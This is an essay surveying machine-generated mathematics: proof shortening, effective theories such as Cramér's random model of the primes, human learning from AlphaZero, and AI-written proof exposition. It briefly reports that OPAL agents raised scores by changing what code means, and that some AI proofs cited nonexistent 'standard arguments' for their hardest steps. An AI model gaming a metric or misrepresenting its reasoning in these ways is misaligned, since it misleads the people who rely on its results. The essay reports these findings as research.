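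Other tools aim at that problem. Proof-Refactor extracts lemmas from generated proofs. OPAL lets agents edit a whole library and scores them on six measures, including length and duplication of Mathlib. Liu and colleagues report that OPAL's agents achieve larger gains than single human changes do. They also report that when agents worked without the contract that normally governs their changes, nearly half of the improvements the system accepted failed a later check of their meaning, so agents can improve a score by changing what the code means.

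Sernau's shortened Riemann proof is the most extreme case of machine shortening so far. Like the competition results, it suggests that much of the length of machine proofs is avoidable.

### Short, reusable and still obscure

A shorter proof isn't always more useful to a person. For the two-squares theorem, a three-line Lean proof multiplies out the brackets but offers no explanation. A more explanatory proof, which first builds the Gaussian integers and their norm, would make the file longer unless the author could import them from Mathlib.

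Citation counts can also mislead. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) mapped 8.4 million links among some 308,000 declarations and found that the most central ones reflect how Lean works more than what matters in mathematics. Automation adds to the distortion because, as Aksenov and colleagues point out, a single call to a tactic can expand into many references to basic facts that the author never thought about. A rule for chaining two equations together may collect far more citations than an idea that changes how people think about a subject.

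Some of what people reuse from a proof isn't in the code. In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) argues that a paper also conveys why its author chose the problem and how they reasoned their way to the result, which machine-generated formal scripts do not. Lehalle also proposes dividing a proof at certain points and recording which axioms each part depends on. Readers could then see where someone might strengthen the result and which steps would carry over to another theory. This information bears more directly on whether a proof can be adapted than line or citation counts do.

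People also need understanding to find results they could reuse. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. A library may contain exactly the right lemma, but that is little use to someone who doesn't know to look for it.

A more direct test of reuse would measure how much a library helps with new proofs. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) sets out such a test for VSCL, a Lean library that includes results on the accuracy of numerical algorithms. A coding agent formalizes proofs from new research papers with and without access to the library, and the researchers compare the time it takes, the text it has to process and the amount of Lean code it submits. Access could make the agent slower if searching for a suitable lemma takes longer than proving the result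 itself. Running the same test with an AI-written and a human-written library on the same subject would measure which is easier for an agent to reuse. Finding out which is easier for people would require testing mathematicians too.

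## Could people work with an effective theory of machine-made mathematics?

A mathematical library that nobody can read through may still follow patterns that people can learn. Physicists often use effective theories, which predict how something behaves at one level, within stated limits, without tracking the detail beneath. Mathematicians could try to build one for machine-made mathematics.

### How a gas law ignores molecules

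A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. It would take six numbers per molecule to describe where each one is and how it is moving. The ideal gas law relates just four quantities:

PV = NkT

Here P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature above absolute zero, and k a constant of nature.

The law follows from a short calculation. Suppose a molecule of mass m bounces between two opposite walls a distance L apart, at speed v perpendicular to them. It hits the same wall every 2L/v seconds and delivers a momentum of 2mv each time, so its average force on the wall is mv²/L. The pressure P is force divided by the wall's area, and L times that area is the volume V, so one molecule contributes mv²/V to the pressure. Together, N molecules give PV = N × (the average of mv²), so the result depends on the molecules only through their number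 and this average, which temperature measures.

The calculation can ignore so much because the two scales are far apart. A molecule is about a third of a nanometre across, and a one-litre box is ten centimetres wide. So many molecules hit a pressure gauge that their chance differences cancel. An average over N independent contributions typically varies by about one part in √N, which for a litre of air is less than one part in 100 billion.

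The law assumes that molecules take up no room and don't attract each other, so physicists know where to expect errors. Johannes van der Waals corrected for both effects in 1873. For one mole (44 grams) of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the correction changes the calculated pressure by about 0.4 percent. In a half-litre container, the simple law gives 50 bar and the corrected one gives 40, which is much closer to the real value.

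The Navier–Stokes equations are also an effective theory, since they treat a fluid as continuous. OpenAI's proof shows that the fluid speeds they predict can become infinite. This does not happen in a real fluid, because the equations stop describing it once the motion involves distances comparable to those between molecules.

People can sometimes work out a theory's limits before they know the deeper theory underlying it. Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of beta decay, a form of radioactivity, treated the particles involved as meeting at a single point. It worked well at low energies, but at several hundred billion electronvolts its formulas gave probabilities above 1. Physicists therefore knew roughly where the theory had to fail long before they detected the W boson, the particle it left out, in 1983.

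### The same idea for a library of proofs

In the mathematical version, people would learn a small set of concepts, rules of thumb and organizing theorems, and leave the details to machines. Someone who knew the theory could take a statement that nobody has looked up and say whether the library probably contains a proof or a refutation, what sort of argument to expect, and how much to trust the guess.

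The term "effective theory" comes from physics. The closest proposals for mathematics use other terms, and each covers only part of the idea, so a full version has to combine several of them. Barkeshli and colleagues, for example, compare AI systems exploring mathematics to a probe sent to an unknown planet. People would first want to know whether the planet is round, but they would also regret not hearing about a lake of helium-3 at its south pole. An effective theory would describe the general features of the mathematics, and people would still need some way to learn about unusual details like the lake.

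The proposal also differs from Yu and Jia's requirement that every proof have a shortened version. A shortened proof helps someone who has already decided to study a particular result, while an effective theory covers many results at once, including those nobody has read.

### A random model of the primes

Number theorists already have something close to an effective theory of the primes. Primes are spread out much as if they occurred at random, even though whether a particular number is prime is not a matter of chance. In the 1790s, Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed from tables that near n, about one number in log n is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. That is about one in 7 near 1,000 and one in 18 near 100 million.

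In 1936 Harald Cramér turned this rule into a random model in which each whole number n counts as "prime" with probability 1/log n, independently of the others. Adding up these probabilities for the numbers below 10⁸ gives a prediction of about 5,762,208 primes. The true count is 5,761,455.

The model also predicts the size of its own error. Its random counts typically vary by about √(x/log x), which is 2,330 when x is 10⁸, and the actual error is about 750. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the error in the prime count never grows much faster than √x, so a one-sentence rule suggested the right answer decades before Alpöge and Claude produced 17 million lines of proof.

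The model does much worse on twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. If the tosses are independent, n and n + 2 are both prime with probability about 1/(log n)². That predicts about 333,500 pairs below 10⁸, but there are 440,312. The same reasoning predicts about the same number of pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime. There is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

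G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had already worked out in 1923 how to correct for this. For each small prime p, the correction compares the true chance that p divides neither n nor n + 2 with the chance if p dividing one were independent of p dividing the other.

- For p = 2, the true chance is 1/2, because n and n + 2 are both odd or both even. Independence would give 1/4, so the estimate doubles.
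- For p = 3, n must avoid two of the three possible remainders, which leaves a chance of 1/3. Independence would give 4/9, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4.
- For any larger p, the true chance is 1 − 2/p, independence would give (1 − 1/p)², and the ratio gets closer to 1 as p grows.

Multiplying all the ratios gives about 1.3203. For pairs that differ by 6, only the ratio for p = 3 changes. It becomes 3/2 instead of 3/4 because n and n + 6 leave the same remainder when divided by 3, so there should be twice as many of these pairs as twin primes.

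| Below 10⁸ | Method | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 1/log n | 5,762,208 | 5,761,455 |
| Consecutive numbers, both prime | Independent tosses | about 333,500 | 1 |
| Twin prime pairs | Independent tosses | about 333,500 | 440,312 |
| Twin prime pairs | Hardy–Littlewood | 440,368 | 440,312 |
| Prime pairs differing by 6 | Hardy–Littlewood | about 880,700 | about 879,900 |

The corrected prediction for twin primes is off by 56 in 440,312. Nobody has to inspect a single twin prime to make it.

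### Where the simple model fails

Cramér's model also predicts that a short stretch of numbers starting near x, of length (log x)³, contains about (log x)² primes. When x is 10¹⁰⁰, that means about 53,000 primes among 12 million numbers. As x grows, chance variation should become a smaller percentage of the count, and beyond some point every such stretch should come close to the prediction.

Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, Atle Selberg proved in 1943 that almost all such stretches behave this way. In 1985 Helmut Maier showed that there are infinitely many exceptions, though it had been natural to expect none. Some stretches have too many primes and others too few, by percentages that do not shrink to zero as x grows. The same happens with any other fixed exponent above 1 in place of 3.

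The cause is again divisibility, as a small example with the number 30 shows. Of the six numbers just after a multiple of 30, the second to sixth are all divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so beyond the smallest cases only the first can be prime. Primes larger than 5 can leave eight different remainders when divided by 30, and in the long run they are spread equally among the eight. A number with one of those remainders is therefore 30/8, or 3.75, times as likely to be prime as an average number of its size. The expected number of primes among the six is thus 3.75 times the average density of primes. The simple model predicts 6 times the average density, which is 60 percent too high.

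Maier replaced 30 with a product of many more primes. He showed that the imbalance persists even in stretches so long that one would expect it to average out.

In 1995 Andrew Granville used Maier's idea to raise the model's estimate of the longest gaps between primes by about 12 percent. Number theorists still use the random model, but they know that small divisors can make its predictions inaccurate, much as the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate when molecules are crowded together.

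### Kepler and the stenographer

Aryal sees a precedent for turning machine proofs into a theory in the work of Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler. Brahe spent decades recording the positions of planets and stars without a telescope, but could not find a simple account of Mars's motion that fitted his observations. Kepler inherited the records and changed several assumptions. He measured from the true sun instead of an imaginary one that moves at constant speed, and found that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. An ellipse then fitted Mars best, and errors that had exceeded four degrees fell below a sixtieth of a degree.

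Such an account can make accurate predictions, as another of Kepler's laws shows. The square of a planet's orbital period in years equals the cube of its distance from the sun, measured in multiples of Earth's distance. At a distance of 1.524, Mars should take 1.88 years to orbit the sun, and it does. Uranus, which astronomers discovered 150 years after Kepler's death, is 19.2 times as far from the sun as Earth and takes 84 years, as the law predicts. Isaac Newton showed after Kepler's death that a force directed towards the sun accounts for Kepler's laws.

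Aryal suggests that mathematicians now have data on a scale that could support a similar change. So far the work resembles Brahe's collection of observations more than Kepler's discovery of laws. Aryal's measurements describe how proofs are built. For instance, OpenAI's proofs combine the various kinds of step in different proportions from Mathlib's, and the difference is 5.8 times the difference between a random sample of Mathlib and the rest of it. Such regularities could help predict what the next machine proof will look like, but not which theorems are true.

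A short description of the data isn't enough for understanding either. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, imagine a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. The result could be much shorter, but nobody would understand the planets any better. According to Queloz and Beckmann, people understand a subject when they have a mental model of how its parts depend on each other. Understanding brings compression with it because people don't need to store separately what they can predict from the model.

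Sernau's shortened machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be just a more compact record of the original, or it could be a step towards general laws like the ones Kepler found for planetary motion. That depends on whether someone who studies the shorter version can predict what happens in a case that nobody has worked out.

In *The Second Machine Turn*, Asvin G. (2025) applies a similar idea to mathematical concepts, which can let people predict the outcome of a long computation without carrying it out. For example, one could estimate the area under the curve y = x² from 0 to 1 by adding up the areas of a million thin rectangles. Someone who knows calculus can instead evaluate x³/3 at both ends and subtract to get 1/3.

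Asvin G. views all of mathematics as an experimental science that explores patterns in computation. One example is Leonhard Euler's equation 1 + 2 + 3 + … = −1/12, which is false for ordinary sums but gave consistent results in several problems. About a century later, mathematicians found out where and why it worked. Putting s = −1 into the sum that defines the zeta function gives Euler's series, but that sum is valid only when the real part of s is above 1. Riemann's extension of the function does equal −1/12 at s = −1.

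AI makes this view of mathematics more natural because the person who interprets a result no longer has to be the one who produced it. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, writes that mathematicians are used to being "telescope and astronomer in one", and that AI is changing this. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) treats AI systems as objects of experimental study that also provide new ways to investigate mathematics. The comparison with astronomy is limited because a mathematician, unlike an astronomer, can ask for a formal proof of a prediction.

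### Interpreters of a library

In one proposal, machines would do much of the work of building the theory. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue in *Mathematics of the Future* that mathematicians will still have to interpret and communicate mathematics even if they play a secondary role in discovering it. As McBurnett describes their plan, AI agents would distil a vast library of machine-found results into a form suited to people, and mathematicians would interpret it. McBurnett also reports a disclosure that Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July and held these views before then.

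The title of the essay's section "The Mathematical Library of Babel" alludes to a Jorge Luis Borges story about a library of every possible book, nearly all of them gibberish. Even if every proof in a machine-made library were correct, readers would still struggle to find the ones worth reading. The short version of *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), also by Etingof and Gerovitch, adds that people will remain contributors because any library is finite while mathematics is infinite. This means there will always be unanswered questions, but people may not be able to answer them.

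Ted Chiang imagined a bleaker version in "Catching crumbs from the table", a 2000 short story in *Nature*, later retitled "The Evolution of Human Science". Enhanced "metahumans" are so far ahead that ordinary scientists no longer do original research. They practise "hermeneutics", interpreting the metahumans' work by taking apart their devices and observing their experiments. *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a post on the blog 4gravitons, calls this picture "oddly familiar" and argues that real science is closer to it than one might think.

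An effective theory would let people predict what the next device will do before seeing it, whereas Chiang's scientists examine finished things one at a time. People could also check an account that a machine has written for them by using it to make predictions and comparing those with formal proofs, so they wouldn't have to trust the machine.

In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) claims that human understanding can deepen even while producing interesting mathematics depends on it less. Litt assumes that AI will soon outperform people at most or all parts of mathematics, and worries that academic institutions, as now designed, could let human understanding stall. An effective theory is one form the deeper understanding could take, but someone has to pay people to develop and learn it.

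### A cheat sheet for 22 million theorems

In March 2026, Terence Tao and Damek Davis launched a contest that tests part of the idea. It concerns sets with an operation, written *, that combines two elements into one. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as the commutative law, x * y = y * x. Each problem is to determine whether every such set that satisfies one law must also satisfy another. The problems draw on a collection of 4,694 laws, and therefore 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, according to *Birkhoff in 8.7 KB*, a contestant's account. An earlier project led by Tao had settled the question for every pair, with formal proofs in Lean.

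Contestants had to write a "cheat sheet" of at most 10 kilobytes that would help small, cheap language models answer such questions. Listing the 22 million answers at one bit each would take about 2.75 megabytes, 275 times the limit, so a good sheet has to contain general rules.

One such rule uses only the first letter on each side of an equation. If both sides of the first law start with the same letter, and the two sides of the second law start with different letters, the first law does not imply the second. For example, both sides of the associative law, x * (y * z) = (x * y) * z, start with x, but the sides of the commutative law, x * y = y * x, start with x and y, so the associative law does not imply the commutative law. The rule works because if x * y always equals x, any expression equals its first letter, so the first law holds and the second fails. This one-line rule settles many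 of the 22 million questions and also explains the answers.

Tao reported in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026) that the small models did no better than chance without help. When the contest opened, the right prompt or sheet raised their success rate to between 55 and 60 percent. By the end of the first stage, several contestants had written sheets that gave reasonable accuracy. A second stage requires Lean proofs or disproofs as well as answers.

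The contest shows that people can measure how much of a machine-checked library fits on a few pages. The choice of test matters because only about 37 percent of the implications in the whole collection are true, so always answering "no" would be right 63 percent of the time. The main test sets remove that advantage by including roughly equal numbers of true and false cases. However, the readers were language models, and a sheet that improves their guesses may not teach a person anything. The 22 million questions are also far more alike than the contents of a general library would be.

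### Does mathematics have separate scales?

A gas law can leave out individual molecules because they are numerous, nearly interchangeable and mostly independent. Changing one molecule's speed makes no measurable difference to the pressure. The steps of a proof are different because one wrong step can ruin the proof.

The random model of the primes works for much the same reason as the gas law. A count of primes below 10⁸ is the sum of a very large number of small contributions, and most irregularities cancel. There is no such cancellation in the question of whether one particular equation has a solution. So effective theories seem more likely for questions about large collections, such as how many equations of a certain type have solutions, than for questions about single objects.

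Mathematics does have one separation that is cleaner than any in physics, between a theorem's statement and its proof. The gas law lets people ignore molecules only approximately, but what follows from a theorem does not depend at all on how it was proved. People therefore need only the statement to use a theorem, and most people who use the classification of finite simple groups rely on this. They could safely build on machine theorems in the same way, without understanding the proofs, as long as they understand the statements. They would still need the proofs, or some account of them, to adapt the methods.

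Experts may already have informal theories about methods too, such as the recurring patterns of argument in analysis. A rule of thumb can be worth teaching even if it is too inexact to formalize in Lean.

The theory might also fail because the library has no simple pattern. If only a small part of formal mathematics compresses well, as Aksenov and colleagues argue, then no short theory could cover everything machines can prove. But people would only need a theory of the part that interests them.

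### Guesses, theorems and exceptions

An engineer can use a gas law that is wrong by half a percent, but a single exception disproves a general mathematical claim. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who predicted a prime each time would be right in the first 40 cases, even though the claim that the formula always gives a prime is false.

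An effective theory can suggest theorems but can't replace their proofs. People could use it to guess, and machines could then look for a proof or a counterexample. When this search takes little compute, a wrong guess does little harm. Errors are more dangerous when the theory leads people to think a question isn't worth asking, since nobody will then check the answer.

Evidence from calculation can also mislead, and a good theory can help guard against that. A whole number can be given the value +1 if it is 1 or a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number of different primes, and 0 if some prime divides it more than once. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that for x above 1, the sum of these values up to x always stays between −√x and √x. Calculations into the billions supported this. However, a random model treats the values as coin tosses, and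 the running total of a long enough series of tosses will eventually exceed such a limit. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985, although nobody has found a specific number at which it fails.

The random model was right about Mertens's conjecture, but it can miss a consistent bias in one direction. Under Cramér's coin tosses, the number of primes should be above the sum of 1/log n about as often as below it. In exact counts, the number of primes has always been slightly below the sum, apart from trivial cases at the very start. Someone who trusted the model would have missed this pattern. Someone who trusted the counts would have thought it permanent, but Littlewood proved in 1914 that it reverses infinitely often. The first reversal is probably near 10³¹⁶.

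Borretti's more basic objection, in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* (2026), is that people can study machine mathematics only until getting from elementary mathematics to the frontier takes more than a lifetime, however narrowly they specialize. Borretti also expects machines to become better than people at teaching and organizing mathematics.

An effective theory could reduce how much people must learn to reach the frontier, just as a student of gases does not have to learn the history of every molecule. This works only if the frontier can be described in terms that people can learn. Kepler's laws use ellipses, areas and times, which astronomers already knew. If a machine library's regularities involve concepts that rest on thousands of other new concepts, stating the regularities briefly won't help much. Chess provides some evidence that people can learn concepts from machines, but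 chess players already know the rules of the game.

### How to tell whether a theory is any good

A theory of machine mathematics should predict results that its developers have not seen. Mathematicians could have tested such a theory on OpenAI's October release by writing down their predictions for the 372 problems in advance, and they could do this for a future release. Counterexamples settled only 21 percent of the October problems, so a useful theory would have had to predict whether a counterexample would settle each problem with more than 79 percent accuracy, the score someone would have got by always guessing no.

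An effective theory should also state where it stops working. Its users can test it by attaching a probability to each prediction and checking whether about nine in ten of their "90 percent" predictions come true. But averages can hide rare failures. By Selberg's theorem, the random model is right about almost all stretches of a certain length, so a random sample would probably have missed Maier's exceptions. People or machines have to look for failures deliberately.

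People must be able to learn the theory during an ordinary education. Queloz and Beckmann argue that human understanding is compact partly because people have to demonstrate it in conversation and pass it on. A system trained only to predict accurately has to do neither, and may end up with what they call "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to read. Developers who want an effective theory from a machine would therefore have to reward it for being teachable as well as accurate.

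Etingof and Gerovitch suggest that students learn in a small laboratory led by a faculty member. The students would discuss a problem and take notes, and an AI would respond to the notes. The students would then check different parts of the response and write up what they learned in a shared document. Measures of success would include the participants' development as well as the number of results. Oral examinations would test whether students had mastered the material. A group like this could test an effective theory by teaching it to new students and then giving them problems that the document does not discuss.

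Finally, a theory should lead people to good new questions. Barkeshli and colleagues similarly say that a machine that discovers mathematics should select a few of its results as especially interesting, explain why, and propose a research programme. The random model of the primes has led human mathematicians to new questions, since Maier's exceptions to it led Granville to a new estimate of prime gaps. But Maier's theorem came almost two centuries after Gauss's tables, and the model covers only one subject.

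## Can machines explain to people what they have found?

Machine proofs would be less of a problem for human understanding if machines could also teach them. The best controlled evidence that people can learn what a machine has discovered comes from games, where researchers can measure how well the machine plays and how much its students improve. In mathematics, experts have only recently begun to grade how well AI systems explain their proofs.

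### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the program for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

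AlphaZero's neural network turns a chess position into thousands of numbers, while a search program explores possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered. They looked for weights on these numbers that would give the preferred continuation a higher weighted total at each step, and they called the resulting set of weights a concept. To keep the concept simple, they chose the smallest weights that worked, which left most of them at zero. If AlphaZero preferred a continuation because it made the pieces more active, for example, the nonzero weights should be on the numbers that rise with activity.

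To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version would score about 61 percent of the points in a match against the weaker one.

Many of the concepts found this way could have been familiar, or have applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tried teaching each concept to an early version of AlphaZero, one that rarely chose the finished program's moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training on a good concept's positions improved the student much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The researchers then kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games. This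 removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. At those rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 concepts survive both stages.

The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
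|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to just under half. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king more exposed, so White could later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. The grandmasters found some of these ideas useful but "not natural".

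Four people are a very small sample, and none of them studied random AlphaZero puzzles as a comparison. They may have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than to apply particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely for players who constantly search for unusual ideas.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

The Go champion Lee Sedol lost to another DeepMind program, AlphaGo, in March 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied how professional play changed afterwards. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare each of 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021 with the best alternative. The quality of human moves changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. Players also began to depart earlier in the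 game from sequences played in previous games.

Shin and colleagues found several signs that the players had done more than memorize the programs' moves. About 60 percent of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though by move 21, 99 percent of games have reached a sequence never seen before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line.

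The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes two further studies that make a causal link more likely. In one, the improvement began when a free Go program became available in early 2017, and younger players gained the most. In the other, players in the Korean army who had no access to such a program did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

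Go programs are now standard tools for serious study, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. They usually don't explain their moves in words, but a player can try a move, see how the estimated chance of winning changes, and work out why. This method has taught people only part of what the programs can do. No human has reached a rating of 3,900, while an early successor to AlphaGo reached 5,185.

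### When people keep what a machine discovers

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,155 people that tested whether a machine's discovery can persist among people after the machine is gone. Participants chose ten moves through a network in which each move gained or lost points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach much larger rewards later. People tend to avoid losses, and only one of the 600 participants in all-human groups discovered this strategy.

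Each group had five "generations" of eight players, who learned by watching someone from the generation before. In 15 groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had learned the strategy through trial and error. In nine of those groups, people in the last generation still used the strategy, although nobody after the second generation had watched a machine. Yet only about 30 to 50 percent of the players in each generation described the strategy when asked how they had approached the task.

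Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine can change how people solve problems if its strategy is hard for people to discover, easy to learn, and visibly better. In their experiment, players could see each other's average scores, and 87 percent chose to learn from the best performer available. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has not met these conditions. Its predictions are extremely useful, but according to Brinkmann and colleagues, they have not yet given people new intuitions about proteins.

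Machine proofs are often more like AlphaFold's predictions than like Go moves. A Go program can give feedback on thousands of moves, and a student soon finds out whether a guess was good. The most important idea in a long proof may appear only once, and no score shows the reader which idea it is. Mathematicians also need to know why an idea works, while a chess player can win with a pattern without being able to explain it. Schut and colleagues relied on the grandmasters' ability to infer an idea from examples, and they acknowledge that other subjects may require new words.

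Even in chess, a program's ideas may not closely match human ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy from deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play. Ideas in deeper layers can still be teachable, since Schut and colleagues took their concepts from late layers of AlphaZero. But someone who looks only for familiar concepts may miss what makes a program strong.

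### How well AI systems write up their proofs

Tao complains that mathematical writing by AI often dwells on trivial steps and rushes through, or even obscures, the new and interesting ones. He also says it tends to leave out the overview that would help readers decide whether the argument is worth their time. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes the first problem from personal experience. Elementary details get several paragraphs, while the main point is "hidden in a turn of phrase".

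Tao's other complaint is that a proof can be too polished. When people write up a difficult argument, they often leave signs of struggle, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao calls this "natural friction" and values it because it shows readers where to slow down. As a young mathematician, he filled the margins of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, but working through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. If an AI makes every step read equally smoothly, readers lose these signs.

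Authors can also help by describing their false starts, which AI companies rarely do for their models. Leech and colleagues report that only ten of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release came with a summary of what the model had tried.

The most careful evaluations come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems whose solutions they have not made public. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten problems to four systems and had at least two experts review each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system wrote it. For seven of the problems, at least one solution needed no more than minor revisions. The reviewers' comments repeatedly confirmed Tao's first complaint. One solution paused to explain that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1, while others appealed to "standard arguments" for the hardest step when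 those arguments did not exist or were not enough.

The overall grades understate how much the writing needed work, because a correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded below "minor revisions", however bad the exposition. For example, two solutions to a problem about lattices (regular grids of points) were rated essentially flawless. One reviewer said the first followed the human strategy but "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Another found the arguments in the second so tangled and unmotivated that they were hard to check line by line.

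Some of the writing was good. The reviewers thought ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a problem in computability theory was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human one. Its solution to a problem about matroids, which generalize the idea of independence from linear algebra, was clear but omitted the crucial step.

The matroid case suggests a second explanation for Tao's complaint. A system may treat a step briefly because it has no valid argument for it, so asking for more detail can reveal a mathematical error as well as improve the writing.

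In October, First Proof tested newer systems on ten more problems. Reviewers now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). ProofCouncil, which academics built using several commercial models, solved nine of the ten, but the quality of its explanations varied widely. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that four of its submissions received full marks for exposition. About a third had negative average scores for exposition, and First Proof (2026) describes the writing as "generally weak".

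These scores are limited evidence about machine-scale mathematics. The problems all had human solutions of at most 12 pages, so they don't test whether a system can explain an argument hundreds of times longer. Reviewers did not score the human solutions alongside the AI ones, so the results don't show how far the AI solutions fall short of ordinary mathematical writing, which can also be bad.

### Explaining a proof by naming its motifs

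Research on how programmers read code suggests what a better explanation might contain. Consider this short program:

```
best = prices[0]
for p in prices:
    if p > best:
        best = p
```

An experienced programmer recognizes a common pattern, or motif, in the code and reads the whole thing as "find the highest price" without having to follow it line by line.

Stan Letovsky studied this skill for a PhD completed in 1988, using transcripts of programmers who thought aloud while maintaining software. He also designed a program that searched code for motifs from a library and replaced each one with its name. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that something similar could help with AI proofs, since proofs closely resemble programs. An obscure proof might be much easier to understand if it were rewritten in an equivalent form using motifs that mathematicians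 already know. For example, a reader who recognizes the motif "take a smallest counterexample and find a smaller one" in a proof of the four-colour theorem will understand the purpose of the next few pages.

Letovsky's proposal could also help with Tao's first complaint. Once a reader has recognized the familiar motifs, the rest is probably the new part of the proof. An explanation could describe each routine step in a sentence and devote most of its length to the rest. It would have to suit its audience, because a motif that an expert recognizes may be new to a student. It would also have to explain how the motifs fit together, since a proof made entirely of familiar motifs can still combine them in a new way.

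A system that uses a known idea without naming it can miss published results that would help. This happened with a First Proof problem about weighted coin tosses, in which each head adds a fixed amount to a total. The human authors regarded their main new idea as the connection with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is about how many subsets of a list of numbers have a sum of at least zero. ProofCouncil used a nearly identical criterion in its partial solution but never mentioned the conjecture. If it had recognized the connection, it could have used a published theorem to settle every case in which the probability of heads is at most 10⁻⁴⁶.

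Letovsky is not a mathematician, and he presents the idea tentatively and reports no experiment on readers. Recognizing motifs also does not guarantee understanding. For example, a reader might see that a proof uses induction without seeing why induction works in this case but fails in a similar one.

### Training systems to explain

Developers could reward an AI system for simple proofs as well as correct ones. Letovsky suggests measuring a proof's size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. Anything already in the library doesn't count towards the size, so a proof measures shorter when it uses concepts that mathematicians know. New definitions should count, since readers have to learn them. If a system shortens a 1,000-line proof to 400 lines by adding 100 lines of definitions and lemmas, the new proof should count as 500 lines. If the additions didn't count, the system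 could move almost the whole proof into them and reduce its measured size to one line.

Rewarding brevity would discourage repetition, but it wouldn't be enough to make proofs clear. OTTER's short but opaque proof about groups would score well. The reward could also make a system cut the examples and motivation that an explanation needs.

Another approach is to ask for a more general or more informative result before the special case. One First Proof problem asked whether certain spaces built from crossing arcs can always be shrunk to a point. All four systems correctly answered no. ProofCouncil also showed that the space in its example is a sphere, which topologists already know can't be shrunk to a point. This stronger result explained the answer better, and several reviewers thought the argument was close to how a mathematician would write it.

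A more general statement doesn't always have this effect. The two-squares theorem extends to numbers of the form a² + nb² for any whole number n:

(a² + nb²)(c² + nd²) = (ac − nbd)² + n(ad + bc)²

The product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares: (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². A system can prove this by multiplying out the brackets, but the expansion doesn't explain to readers why such a formula exists. It would be more informative to ask which other numbers of squares have a formula like this, with terms built from products such as ac and bd. Adolf Hurwitz proved in 1898 that such formulas exist only for 1, 2, 4 and 8 squares. Expanding one formula can't establish this, because the proof must also show why there is none for three squares or any other number.

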